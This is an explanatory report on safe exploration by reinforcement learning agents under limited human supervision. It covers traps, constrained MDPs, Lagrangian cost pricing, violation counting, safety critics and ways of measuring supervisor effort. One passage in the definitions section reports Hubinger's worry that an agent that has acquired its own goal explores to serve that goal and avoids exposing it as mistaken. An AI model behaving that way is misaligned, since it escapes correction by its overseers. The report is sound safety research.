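# Safe exploration by learning agents with limited human supervision

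## Why learning by trial and error needs outside help

Safe exploration is the problem of letting a machine learn by trying unfamiliar actions while keeping the harm it does during the learning within a stated limit. A learner that starts with no data on what its actions do will sometimes pick a harmful one. A human supervisor can prevent some of the harm by watching the learner, blocking its actions or answering its questions. But people have limited time, and a learning machine may take millions of actions, so research on safe exploration has to work within limits on both harm and human effort.

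Most of this work belongs to reinforcement learning, which the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes as a class of methods for sequential decision making. An agent (the learning program) acts on an environment (everything outside the agent), observes the result, and adjusts its behavior.

### A robot in a building with stairs

A wheeled robot might have to learn to deliver parcels in an office building with an open stairwell. At each time step the robot is in a *state*, which consists of its position, its battery charge and whether it is carrying a parcel. It picks an *action*, such as rolling one step forward. It then enters a new state and receives a *reward*, a number that scores what just happened, say +50 for a delivery and −1 for every step. A *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, and learning means changing the policy to increase the total reward.

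If the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the robot got there, the set-up is a *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function, and a distribution over starting states. The robot does not know the transition function at first. If it did, it could compute a good policy without trying any actions.

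An agent that doesn't know in advance what its actions will do has to explore. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes exploration as taking actions that don't seem ideal on current information but help the agent learn about its environment. The simplest exploration rule, epsilon-greedy, makes the agent act at random a fixed fraction of the time. Suppose a delivery robot acts at random one time in ten, can move in four directions, and passes the edge of a stairwell once per delivery. Each pass then carries a 2.5% chance of rolling over the edge, and after a hundred deliveries the chance of at least one fall is about 92%. Other rules treat every untried action as excellent until experience shows otherwise, so the robot would try the stairs deliberately. The paper adds that an agent following one coherent exploratory plan for a long time could do more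 harm than one taking random actions.

In most experiments none of this matters, because training runs in *episodes*, attempts with a definite end, after which a *reset* returns the environment to its starting configuration. Resetting a simulator takes almost no effort, but in the building somebody has to carry the robot back up the stairs. If nobody does, the foot of the stairs is a *trap*, a state from which good outcomes can no longer be reached. If the fall has injured someone, carrying the robot back up does not undo the injury. An error that no later good behaviour can repair is a *catastrophe*. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards.

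The usual measure of what learning costs is *regret*, the reward lost by comparison with some reference policy. For an agent trained over $K$ episodes, *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025) gives the standard definition:

$$\text{Regret} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(V^{*}(s_1) - V^{\pi_k}(s_1)\right)\right]$$

Here $V^{\pi_k}(s_1)$ is the expected total reward in an episode that starts in state $s_1$ and follows the policy used in episode $k$, and $V^{*}(s_1)$ is the same for the best possible policy. Theorists look for algorithms whose regret grows more slowly than the running time, so that the average loss per step goes to zero. A robot that falls down the stairs loses at most one episode's reward if it is reset afterwards, but without resets it loses all the reward it would have earned from then on, and regret grows in proportion to time.

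### Heaven or Hell

Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a tiny decision process they call "Heaven or Hell". The agent has two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever.

The robot must choose between two unmarked doors in the building. One leads to the mail room, where it earns a reward of 1 at every step from then on, and the other leads to an open shaft, where it earns 0 from then on. Suppose there are two such buildings, identical except that the mail room is on the left in building A and on the right in building B. The robot's observations before choosing are the same in both, so it must go left with the same probability $p$ in both. Over $T$ steps, its expected regret is $(1-p)T$ in building A and $pT$ in building B. These sum to $T$, so at least one is $T/2$ or more. A better algorithm or more data can't help, because the robot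 gets its first informative observation only after taking a step it can't undo.

Letting the robot wait in the corridor doesn't restore the guarantee. If waiting gives less reward than the mail room does, a robot that waits forever misses out on a fixed amount of reward at every step, in both buildings. Waiting does keep the robot alive, which could be enough for a designer who only wants it to survive.

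The argument holds only if the two doors look exactly alike, and real options seldom do. Amodei and colleagues ask whether someone who wants to learn about tigers should buy a tiger or a book about tigers. Very little prior knowledge is enough to choose the book, but that knowledge has to come from somewhere other than trying both.

### What a guarantee of optimality costs

Regret as defined above compares the agent with what was possible from the beginning. A more lenient standard requires only that the agent eventually do as well as is possible *from wherever it has ended up*. A robot at the bottom of the shaft meets this standard, since no policy would do better there. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that an agent guaranteed to meet even this standard will end up destroyed or incapacitated. Their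 argument has four premises.

1. The agent can rule out no computable environment in advance. An environment is computable if a program can calculate, to any desired precision, the probabilities of what the agent will observe next. The class includes worlds with traps, worlds whose rules change over time, and worlds without resets.
2. The agent is *asymptotically optimal*. In every such environment, the gap between the value of its policy and the best value attainable from its present history shrinks to zero with probability 1. (Value means expected future reward, discounted and scaled to lie between 0 and 1.)
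3. The environment the agent is really in contains no heaven: no course of action brings a value approaching 1, that is, near-maximal reward forever.
4. Destruction stays within reach. Again and again the agent comes into a recognisable kind of situation in which some particular course of behaviour, kept up for $k$ steps, would destroy it with probability at least $\varepsilon$.

Cohen and colleagues derive what they call the "Try Everything" lemma from the first three premises. Under this lemma, the agent must try every computable course of behaviour infinitely often if the occasion for it keeps recurring. Suppose instead that the agent tries one only finitely often, say seven times, although the occasion keeps recurring. Consider a second environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the eighth try and gives maximal reward forever after it. This environment is computable, so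 the agent's guarantee must hold there too. But the agent never makes the eighth try, so it has the same experiences in both environments, and by the third premise its value stays short of 1. In the second environment, a value of 1 was available every time the occasion arose. The gap between the agent's value and the best available value therefore never closes, which contradicts the second premise.

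Given the fourth premise, the chance of surviving $N$ separate tries, each fatal with probability at least $\varepsilon$, is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, which goes to zero as $N$ grows.

The theorem shows that, with probability 1, either the agent is destroyed or its destruction becomes inaccessible, but it does not settle whether the fourth premise holds. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, reasoning that an advanced agent in the real world must have lost a great deal of ability if it has no way left to destroy itself. They acknowledge that the term doesn't fit a chess program, which could never destroy itself.

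The natural premise for a designer to give up is the guarantee of asymptotic optimality in every computable environment. Nobody would think an environment that gives a reward on the eighth try is likely, and the agent has to take it seriously only because the guarantee covers *every* computable environment. A designer can hardly give up the third premise, which concerns the world and not the agent, and Cohen and colleagues add that their conclusions hold for all existing asymptotically optimal agents even without it. The fourth premise is false in a simulator or a padded room, and much of reinforcement learning theory avoids it by studying only environments in which every state can be reached from every other. That is reasonable for a narrow task but doesn't help in a building with stairs, where a fall can do permanent damage. The theorem also doesn't specify when the disaster will happen,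 so it does not show that an agent exploring for a limited time is doomed.

An agent that weighs possibilities by their probability can stop exploring too early to discover a better action. Cohen and colleagues work through an example in which a familiar action gives a reward of 1/2 at every step. A second action either never gives a reward or begins, at some unknown step, to give a reward of 1, and the agent considers these two possibilities equally likely. On the first step, the agent should try the second action once, because doing so has an expected value of 0.5875, against 0.5 for ignoring it. After a failure at step 100, the chance that the second action will ever give a reward is about one in a hundred. Another try is then worth at most about 0.46, so the agent should never try it again, and it won't find out if the rewards begin later. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent that aims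 only to match a mentor, a supervisor who shows on request what they would do, and that leaves the exploring to the mentor.

### Information that makes the problem solvable

Every positive result on safe exploration brings in something the agent could not safely have found out for itself. The common forms are these.

- The designer assumes that all errors are recoverable, so that good behaviour later can always make up for bad behaviour now. According to *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025), nearly all work on sequential decision making does this, openly or tacitly.
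- The designer knows the safety constraint and writes it in, as when a robot helicopter's program overrides the learned policy close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues think this works well while only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them.
- The agent learns in a simulator, or someone resets it after each failure. The simulator has to resemble the world closely enough for the lessons to carry over.
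- The agent starts from behaviour already known to be safe and works outward. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) assumes an initial set of safe states, and *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes initial policies that satisfy the constraint with some margin.
- A supervisor watches, blocks or advises. The agent then needs little or no knowledge of its own at the start, but it uses up human time.

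Some cases don't fit neatly under one item on the list. *Learning When Not to Learn* gives a guarantee for an agent that can face irreparable harm and has no mentor. But the agent can abstain instead of acting, and knowing that abstaining is harmless is already knowledge about what is safe.

*REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) offers some evidence that clever algorithm design is a limited substitute for outside help. It tested seven algorithms, including several designed to learn without resets and several designed for safety, while varying how hard it was to escape a hazard. As escape became harder, every reset-free and safety-oriented method ended up stuck, while learners that received resets continued to learn stably. Policies trained to undo mistakes worked when the mistakes were easy to undo, but failed once the force of the trap exceeded what the motors could deliver.

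### What counts as safe exploration

Amodei and colleagues define safe exploration as ensuring that exploratory actions do not have negative or irrecoverable consequences that outweigh the long-term value of exploring. In their example, a cleaning robot should experiment with mopping strategies but not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

An agent that behaves safely after training may not have been safe during it. A robot that never goes near the stairs may have learned this by falling down them many times. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei therefore score the final policy's safety separately from the average safety cost over the whole of training. In *REVERSAL-BENCH*, MoReFree, an algorithm that plans with a learned model of the world, fell into the trap while exploring, but its final policy crossed the hazard at speed without ever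 getting caught.

Harm from exploration comes from ignorance and would vanish with perfect knowledge, but more knowledge does not fix a wrongly specified reward. A robot rewarded for fast deliveries but not for leaving vases intact will knock over vases even when it knows what will happen. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) builds this distinction into its test environments, which score each agent on a hidden measure of what the designers want. In the reward-gaming tasks, the hidden measure differs from the reward the agent sees. In the safe exploration task, where a robot that is not waterproof must cross an island without touching the water, the two are identical, and the difficulty is staying dry "even during learning".

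Safe exploration can include irreversible actions. Some researchers define it as avoiding them all, but Ray and colleagues object that this rule forbids good irreversible actions along with bad ones. For example, a delivery robot following it could never hand over a parcel permanently.

The term "safe exploration" is disputed. *Safety Gym* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of the benchmark that Ray and colleagues built, calls for algorithms that are "safe even while learning". In a forum post called *Exploring safe exploration*, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger argues against reading this as avoiding accidental mistakes, because it is unclear from whose point of view a mistake counts as accidental. To an engineer outside the system, any unintended failure is an accident, so the term would cover most of AI safety. From the trained model's point of view, an accident would be a failure to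 achieve the model's objective. Preventing such failures only requires making the model more capable, and Hubinger doubts that this is a safety problem at all.

He proposes "improving across-episode exploration" instead. Training already rewards an agent for finding out things that help within the current episode, such as looking round a corner for the parcel. But designers have to deliberately add an incentive to try things that hurt the current episode so that later ones go better, and that incentive can work against the current episode's reward. His extreme example is crashing a real car to get more data about car crashes.

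Rohin Shah replied that machine learning researchers do use "safe exploration" to mean avoiding accidents, as judged by the engineer, and that the existing algorithms all improve exploration in that sense. He thought Hubinger was proposing the agent's own perspective as an alternative, but Hubinger said he had meant the actual reward function. Hubinger is separately concerned that an agent that has acquired its own goal will explore in ways that serve that goal, and not in ways that would reveal it to be mistaken. When Shah asked for a situation that would fit one definition but not the other, Hubinger had none to offer because he doubts that "accidental mistake" has a definite meaning. For current methods, then, the two definitions seem to cover the same work. This report uses the engineer's definition, in which people outside the agent decide what counts as harm and count it from the first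 step of training. Aray, who worked on Safety Gym, expects the boundaries between episodes to become obsolete anyway, and Hubinger's distinction to fade with them.

Another participant in the discussion suggested doing without a special definition. If a catastrophe reduces reward enough to dominate total regret, then any learner with low regret must be safe. But this requires valuing a delivered parcel and an injured bystander on a single scale. Ray and colleagues think designers cannot set that scale reliably, because a penalty for harm that is too small teaches unsafe behaviour, one that is too large may stop the agent from learning anything, and nobody can check which they have chosen before running the algorithm. They would rather state the permitted harm separately, as a constraint.

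## What a safety constraint can require

A *constrained Markov decision process* is the usual way to state the permitted harm separately. After every action the agent receives a *cost* as well as a reward, and it must earn as much reward as it can while keeping its cost within a limit. The delivery robot might incur a cost of 1 for every step it spends within half a metre of the stairwell.

"Within a limit" can mean several things, though, and a policy that passes under one meaning can fail badly under another.

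### Four kinds of constraint

The most common kind limits the expected total cost. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, state the problem for episodes of $H$ steps, which in simplified notation is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} c_h\right]\le\tau$$

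where $r_h$ and $c_h$ are the reward and cost at step $h$, and $\tau$ is the cost limit. An expectation averages over luck, so it hides how the harm is spread. Compare a steady policy that costs 10 in every episode with an erratic one that costs 1,000 in 1% of episodes and nothing in the rest. Both have an expected cost of 10, and both satisfy a limit of 10.

*Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (Carrara, Laroche and colleagues, 2019) shows that an erratic policy can be the best one. When the limit falls between the costs of two options, the best policy can be to toss a weighted coin between them. If one option costs nothing, the other costs 1,000 but earns more, and the limit is 10, the policy picks the costly option 1% of the time.

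A *chance constraint* limits the probability of a bad episode instead:

$$\Pr_{\pi}\left(\sum_{h=1}^{H} c_h > d\right)\le\delta$$

With $d=10$ and $\delta=0.5\%$, the steady policy passes and the erratic one fails. With $d=5$ and $\delta=1\%$, the steady policy fails because it exceeds 5 in every episode, while the erratic one passes because it does so in only 1% of episodes. How far an episode goes over the threshold makes no difference, so a cost of 1,000 counts the same as a cost of 11. Setting $\delta=0$ requires every episode to stay within the limit. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) calls this a constraint with probability one.

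A third kind forbids any violation at any step. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) writes it as

$$s_t\in\mathcal{S}_c\quad\text{for all } t$$

where $\mathcal{S}_c$ is the set of safe states. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (2023) has a similar rule, under which the cost must stay below a known constant at each step of each episode. A robot with a total limit of 10 can spend ten steps beside the stairwell, but a robot under a per-step constraint can't spend one. If a wet floor could make any robot slide into the forbidden strip, then no policy satisfies the constraint with certainty. The 2026 paper avoids this difficulty by assuming that the state and action fully determine the next state.

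The fourth kind suits catastrophes. Let $p_t$ be the probability of a catastrophe at step $t$, given that none has happened before. The chance of getting through $T$ steps is the product of the per-step survival probabilities, and the constraint puts a floor under it:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-p_t)\ \ge\ 1-\delta$$

A risk of catastrophe of 1 in 10,000 per step adds up to about 63% over 10,000 steps, because the chance of survival is $0.9999^{10{,}000}\approx 0.37$. Keeping the total risk to 1% over the same period would require a per-step risk of about one in a million. Similarly, a chance constraint that allows a 1% risk in each episode allows a risk of about 63% over a hundred episodes.

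If the agent runs indefinitely, the risk per step has to fall fast enough to keep its chance of survival from going to zero. If the risk at step $t$ is $1/t$ from the second step on, the chance of surviving to step $T$ is exactly $1/T$, which goes to zero. If the risk is $1/t^2$ instead, the chance of survival never drops below one half. The average risk per step goes to zero in both cases, so a limit on the long-run average would allow both. Some regret bounds also multiply across steps, and they belong with the theorems on how many questions safe learning requires.

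### Putting a price on cost

The standard way to solve the expected-cost problem is the *Lagrangian method*, which replaces the constraint with a penalty on cost.

1. The price $\lambda$ starts at zero.
2. The learner picks the policy with the highest value of reward minus $\lambda$ times cost.
3. It runs that policy for an episode and observes the cost $C_k$.
4. It raises the price if the cost was over the limit and lowers it if the cost was under, but never below zero: $\lambda_{k+1}=\max\{0,\ \lambda_k+\eta\,(C_k-\tau)\}$, where $\eta$ is a step size. Then it goes back to step 2.

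Suppose the robot can take a short route past the stairwell, with a reward of 50 and a cost of 30 per episode, or a detour with a reward of 40 and no cost. The cost limit is 10, the multiplier on cost starts at zero, and the step size is 0.01. The robot first takes the short route, which exceeds the limit by 20, so the multiplier rises to 0.2. The short route is still worth $50-0.2\times 30=44$, so the robot takes it again and the multiplier rises to 0.4. The short route is now worth only 38, so the robot takes the detour. The detour's cost is 10 below the limit, so the multiplier drops to 0.3 and the short route, now worth 41, is again better than the detour. From then on, the robot repeats a cycle of one short trip and two detours, with an average cost of exactly 10.

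The method violates the limit during learning for two reasons. The penalty for harm rises only after the robot has exceeded the limit, and even once the penalty has settled into a narrow range, the policy can keep alternating between too risky and too cautious. A high starting penalty would prevent the first violations, but the designer would have to guess it, as with any fixed penalty, and in the example it would only postpone the cycle.

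In control terms, the penalty weight is a running total of past errors, which tends to overshoot. A refinement called PID Lagrangian also adjusts the weight to the current excess over the safety limit and to how fast that excess is changing. Sootla and colleagues considered it one of the two most successful methods of 2022.

### How cautious episodes cancel harmful ones

Whether the robot in this example counts as safe depends on how one adds up its violations. The net count adds first and discards a negative total afterwards. The positive count discards the negative terms first. With $[x]^+=\max\{0,x\}$ the two are

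$$\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K}(C_k-\tau)\right]^+\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[C_k-\tau\right]^+$$

In 300 episodes the robot takes the short route 101 times. Its total cost is 3,030 and the limit is 3,000, so its net violation is 30. The net violation never exceeds 50, however long the robot runs. But its positive violation is already 2,020 and grows by 20 every three episodes.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (2023) calls the two counts "soft" and "hard" violation and applies them to single steps. In *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024) reject the net count because avoiding a collision today doesn't repair yesterday's crash. This seems right for crashes, but a net count is reasonable for something like tyre wear or spending.

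The choice matters because much of the theory used the lenient count. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) reports that every earlier regret bound for primal-dual algorithms, which adjust the policy and the price together, let violations cancel. Such a bound guarantees safety only for a *mixture policy* that picks one of the training policies at random. In the example, the mixture takes the short route about a third of the time and has an expected cost of about 10, but that average does not protect people near the stairwell during training. The paper gives the first primal-dual algorithm whose regret provably grows more slowly than the number of episodes when violations cannot cancel. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) had already used a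 modified Lagrangian to keep both regret and violation, also without cancellation, to the order of $\sqrt{K}$ over $K$ episodes.

A total of order $\sqrt{K}$ means that the average violation per episode goes to zero, but the total still grows without bound. If the violation in episode $k$ were a $1/\sqrt{k}$ chance of a catastrophe, the robot would be certain to cause one eventually. The positive count, as theorists use it, also still allows some cancellation. Their $C_k$ is the expected cost of the policy in episode $k$, so lucky runs of a policy can offset unlucky runs of the same policy.

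### What it takes to prove low violation

Liu and colleagues proved that a learner can, with high probability, keep the expected cost within the limit $\tau$ in every episode. The learner needs to start with a *strictly safe* policy, one whose expected cost $c^0$ is below $\tau$. The difference $\tau-c^0$ is the *slack*, which the learner uses up by exploring.

Their algorithm, OptPess-LP, begins by running only the safe policy. From the data it estimates the transition probabilities and the costs, and adds a margin to each cost for what it doesn't yet know. These padded estimates shrink as data comes in. When the padded cost of the safe policy has dropped below the midpoint between $c^0$ and $\tau$, the algorithm starts to consider other policies. It admits those with a padded cost of at most $\tau$, and among them it runs the one that would earn most under optimistic estimates of the reward.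 The leading term of its regret is of order

$$\frac{H^3}{\tau-c^0}\sqrt{|\mathcal{S}|^3|\mathcal{A}|K}$$

for $|\mathcal{S}|$ states and $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions, so halving the slack doubles the bound. The opening phase could be very long. For a slack of 1, the proof limits it to something of the order of $H^4|\mathcal{S}|^3|\mathcal{A}|$ episodes. In a toy building with 20 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per episode, that is 320 million, leaving out constants and logarithms. This is an upper bound and the real wait might be far shorter, but the proof doesn't promise that.

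Liu and colleagues offer a Lagrangian algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, for a learner that knows only that a strictly safe policy exists and how far below the limit that policy stays. The algorithm aims below the true limit by a margin that shrinks over time, which keeps the total violation under a constant. However, they let episodes under the limit offset violations in this total, and they say that the algorithm violates the constraint in early episodes.

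Stradi and colleagues use the positive count throughout and let the rewards change arbitrarily from one episode to the next. They give three algorithms, each for a different assumption about what the learner knows.

| Algorithm | What the learner starts with | Violation, with high probability |
|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | A strictly safe policy and its cost | None in any episode |
| OptPess-PrimalDual | The cost of an unknown strictly safe policy | Net total below a constant |
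| SV-OPS | Some policy satisfies the constraint | Positive total of order $\sqrt{K}$ |
| S-OPS | A strictly safe policy and its cost | None in any episode |
| CV-OPS | A strictly safe policy exists | Positive total below a constant |

S-OPS shows that "none in any episode" can still allow a run to exceed the cost limit. Before each episode, it chooses at random between the known safe policy and an exploratory one. Suppose an episode has 100 steps with a cost of at most 1 each, the limit is 10, and the safe policy costs 5. In the first episode, S-OPS picks the safe policy with probability $(100-10)/(100-5)$, about 95%, and otherwise moves at random, which could cost as much as 100. The expected cost is then at most $0.947\times 5+0.053\times 100=10$, so the episode counts as safe, even though there is about a 5% chance of a run that could cost ten times the limit.

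CV-OPS starts without a safe policy, so it spends a fixed number of episodes finding one and then switches to S-OPS. The bound on this search grows with the fourth power of one over the largest available slack, so halving the slack multiplies the bound by sixteen. Some dependence on slack is unavoidable. Stradi and colleagues prove that any algorithm whose violation grows more slowly than $\sqrt{K}$ must, in some problems, have regret at least on the order of $\sqrt{K}$ divided by the slack.

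All five results rest on conditions that are easier to meet in a simulator than in a building. Every episode starts afresh, so something must reset the robot. The learner observes a cost at every step. The numbers of states and actions are finite, and the probabilities of the hazards don't change. Of the conditions, a known safe policy is the one a designer can most often supply. SOOPER and ActSafe, two methods that explore outward from safe behaviour, also rely on one. Stradi and colleagues think many applications have a "do-nothing" policy that can serve as the safe policy. A delivery robot can stand still in a corridor, for example, though a car can't safely stop in the fast lane.

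### Who supplies the cost signal

The proofs do not specify where the observed cost comes from. In Safety Gym, the benchmark by Ray and colleagues, simulated robots drive to goals, press buttons or push boxes among hazards. The simulator knows the position of every hazard, so it can compute the cost of each step automatically. A real robot might have a bumper that registers collisions or a map with forbidden areas. Where no sensor measures the harm, a person has to judge it and label the costs, which is a form of supervision.

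In the Safety Gym experiments of Sootla and colleagues, the learner trained at four cost limits in turn, each for 200 epochs of 53,248 steps, or about 10.6 million steps. A person who labelled one step per second would need almost 3,000 hours for each limit. Most steps are harmless, but the person would have to look at them to know. A designer could instead train a classifier on a smaller number of labels, but the constraint would then cover only the harms that the classifier recognises, and the learner could cause other damage while staying within its cost limit.

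### Changing the limit during training

So far the target limit has stayed fixed. Two methods vary it during training, in opposite directions.

Simmer, by Sootla and colleagues, starts training with a strict limit on cost and then loosens it. They noticed that training with a lower limit usually produced smaller bursts of cost, and they suspect this is because the learner quickly finds out which actions are extremely unsafe. Simmer also adds the unused part of the limit to the robot's state. To show why this is needed, they describe two safe paths that cross on the way through a hazard. A robot at the crossing has to account for the cost it has already incurred, because switching paths there would break the limit.

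On Safety Gym, Simmer raised the safety cost limit from 10 to 25 in steps of 5, while PID Lagrangian, the method it was compared with, kept a fixed limit. In PointGoal1, where a simple robot drives to a goal, Simmer finished with a return of 25.24, against 26.23 for PID Lagrangian, and a safety cost per episode of 24.64, against 25.55. Over all of training, its safety cost was 1.77 per hundred steps, against 2.51. Simmer's return was further behind in CarGoal1, at 23.97 against 27.46, but it was higher than PID Lagrangian's in CarPush1.

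Much of the reduction seems to follow directly from the stricter limits. Safety Gym episodes last 1,000 steps, so a learner that spends equal time at limits of 10, 15, 20 and 25 and keeps to each of them will incur 1.75 per hundred steps, while one that keeps to 25 throughout will incur 2.5. Both figures are very close to the measured values. The experiment still shows that a learner can train under stricter limits for most of the time and end up with a comparable policy in most tasks. Simmer needs more training data, however, because it in effect learns a series of policies. The initial burst of violations also remains, and Sootla and colleagues see no way to remove it without assuming more about the environment.

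Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe ESB-CPO in *Efficient Exploration Using Extra Safety Budget in Constrained Policy Optimization*. The method starts with a loose safety constraint and tightens it during training. They argue that a learner under strict constraints from the beginning may settle for a poor route and never find the good one, while a learner that at first ignores the obstacles finds the direct path and can then learn to follow it without collisions. The method extends constrained policy optimization (CPO), which keeps each policy update small and requires the predicted cost to stay within a set limit. ESB-CPO adds an allowance to that limit. The allowance is largest for updates that steer away from unsafe situations, and it shrinks towards zero as training goes on.

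Early in training, the allowance was much larger than the limit. On a task where a drone flies in circles, early returns and costs were close to those of an algorithm with no constraint, and the cost then fell to the limit. Across four tasks, ESB-CPO's returns matched or beat those of the other constrained methods, and its final cost was at or near the limit. Xu and colleagues publish these results as curves and don't report the total cost during training, so there is no figure to compare with Simmer's 1.77.

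Sootla and colleagues wanted less harm during training, while Xu and colleagues wanted a better policy at the end of it. If harm counts from the first step, ESB-CPO is suitable only for simulators. A real robot that ignored the stairwell in its first weeks might well find the fastest way past it, but it could also fall and break before then.

With either method, the designer must set the final limit before training ends. Budgeted reinforcement learning, where "budget" means the cost limit, removes that requirement. Carrara and colleagues train a single policy that takes the limit as an input, so an operator can change it while the system is running. At each step the policy chooses an action and how much cost to permit from then on. Training episodes begin with limits drawn at random from the whole range, which exposes the learner to both cautious and risky behaviour. Carrara and colleagues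 could not prove that the calculation converges, but it did in their experiments with a simulated dialogue system and simulated driving.

### When caution goes too far

Many of these algorithms depend on a *safety critic*, a neural network that estimates how much cost will follow from an action. If its estimates are too low, the agent takes dangerous actions. Researchers therefore built conservative safety critics, which push the estimates upward. Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safe But Not Sorry* that this often raises the estimates too far. If the critic rates nearly everything as costly, its estimates hardly differ between actions, so they give little indication of how to improve the policy.

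Their Uncertain Safety Critic raises cost estimates mainly where they are uncertain, and doubles the increase where the predicted cost is above average. It also corrects its least certain estimates using more certain ones from similar situations. They tested it on Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, and on two other sets of simulated robot tasks. The table gives mean reward and mean cost per episode, in that order. The number after each task, which Bethell and colleagues don't define, appears to be the cost limit.

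| Task | No constraint | Standard critic | Conservative critic | Uncertain Safety Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 (1.0) | 6.57 / 1.05 | 6.60 / 1.02 | 6.56 / 1.03 | 6.55 / 0.96 |
| CarGoal2 (5.0) | 8.74 / 5.36 | 7.54 / 5.65 | 8.65 / 5.28 | 8.84 / 5.05 |
| CarButton1 (5.0) | 6.20 / 9.50 | 5.12 / 5.96 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.38 / 6.01 |
| CarButton2 (5.0) | 7.51 / 10.30 | 2.48 / 4.04 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 7.69 / 6.32 |
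| FetchReach (5.0) | −4.36 / 8.19 | 1.98 / 3.18 | −1.53 / 3.91 | 3.92 / 3.20 |
| HalfCheetah (0.1) | 5.71 / 21.82 | 3.19 / 0.32 | 4.13 / 2.71 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

The new critic earned the highest reward in four of the six tasks, but its advantage in safety is less clear. Bethell and colleagues claim that it reduces violations by about 40%, but their example, CarButton1, compares it with an agent that had no constraint. Both older critics had a slightly lower cost on that task than the new one. The spread between episodes was also about ±2 on the two button tasks, so differences of a few tenths mean little.

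If the listed values are the cost limits, the Uncertain Safety Critic exceeded them in four of the six tasks. On CarButton2, only the standard critic stayed under the limit, and its reward was about a third as high.

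## What a supervision budget counts and how it binds with a risk limit

The limits described so far restrict harm but not human effort. A learner could satisfy most of them if a person checked every one of its millions of steps. A *supervision budget* limits human effort. Researchers count that effort in several units, and a method that needs little supervision in one unit can need a great deal in another.

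### Units of human effort

| Unit | What the supervisor does | Work that goes uncounted |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Marks a recorded step as harmful or harmless | Finding the steps worth labelling |
| Query | Answers when the agent asks | Staying available between questions |
| Intervention | Replaces the agent's action | Watching for the moment to step in |
| Reset | Puts the robot back at its starting position | Noticing that it is stuck, repairing damage |
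| Minute of watching | Looks at what the agent is doing | Deciding and acting once something goes wrong |
| Switch of attention | Leaves other work to take over, or returns to it | The actions performed in between |

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, combine two of these units. They study a robot that learns by imitating a person, who takes over the controls from time to time. They define the *supervisor burden* of an episode as

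$$B = L\cdot C + D$$

where $C$ is the expected number of switches between robot and human control, $L$ is the time one switch takes, and $D$ is the expected number of actions the person performs. The unit of time is one action. Ten takeovers of two actions each involve twenty switches, so they cost $20L+20$. Two takeovers of ten actions each cost only $4L+20$, although the person performs twenty actions either way. If the supervisor has to walk over to the robot and $L$ is 30, the totals are 620 and 140.

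The ranking of two methods can depend on $L$. In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated robot to thread a ring over a peg. Per successful training episode, the person took over 0.88 times and performed 43.6 actions with their new method, ThriftyDAgger, compared with 3.89 times and 19.8 actions with an older method, SafeDAgger. ThriftyDAgger therefore imposes the smaller burden only if the two switches in a takeover together take longer than about eight actions. The additional human actions seem to have taught the robot something, since after training it succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 24 of 100 with SafeDAgger.

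### Few interventions can hide constant watching

In both of those methods the robot decides when to call for help. In other methods the person decides when to step in, so they have to watch all the time. A count of interventions leaves out nearly all of that work.

A user study in the ThriftyDAgger paper shows the difference. Ten people each supervised three simulated robots for 350 time steps per method. With HG-DAgger, where the person decides when to intervene, they had to monitor all three robots throughout. With LazyDAgger, where the robots call for help, they played a card-matching game between calls. They intervened about equally often (10.6 times with HG-DAgger and 10.0 with LazyDAgger), and the robots completed an average of 5.1 tasks with both methods, but with LazyDAgger the participants also found 20.9 pairs of cards. ThriftyDAgger did better on all three measures, with 7.9 interventions,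 9.2 completed tasks and 33 pairs.

The instructions for HG-DAgger prohibited the card game, so the study doesn't measure how much other work a supervisor could have done while watching. A failed attempt also couldn't hurt anyone. When a robot decides when to call for help, a program detects problems instead of a person, and if the program fails to detect one, there may be nobody watching.

Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, describe a scheme in which a person can intervene rarely but still have to watch for a long time. The person blocks each catastrophic action the first time the agent attempts it, and a program stores the combination of state and action and blocks it from then on. If there are ten such combinations, the person intervenes at most ten times, but can't safely stop watching until the agent has attempted all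 ten. If the last attempt comes at step 50,000, the person has watched 50,000 steps to make ten interventions. Abel and colleagues add that the person must notice some dangers well in advance, because a fast car can't stop at the last second.

### How well people watch and check

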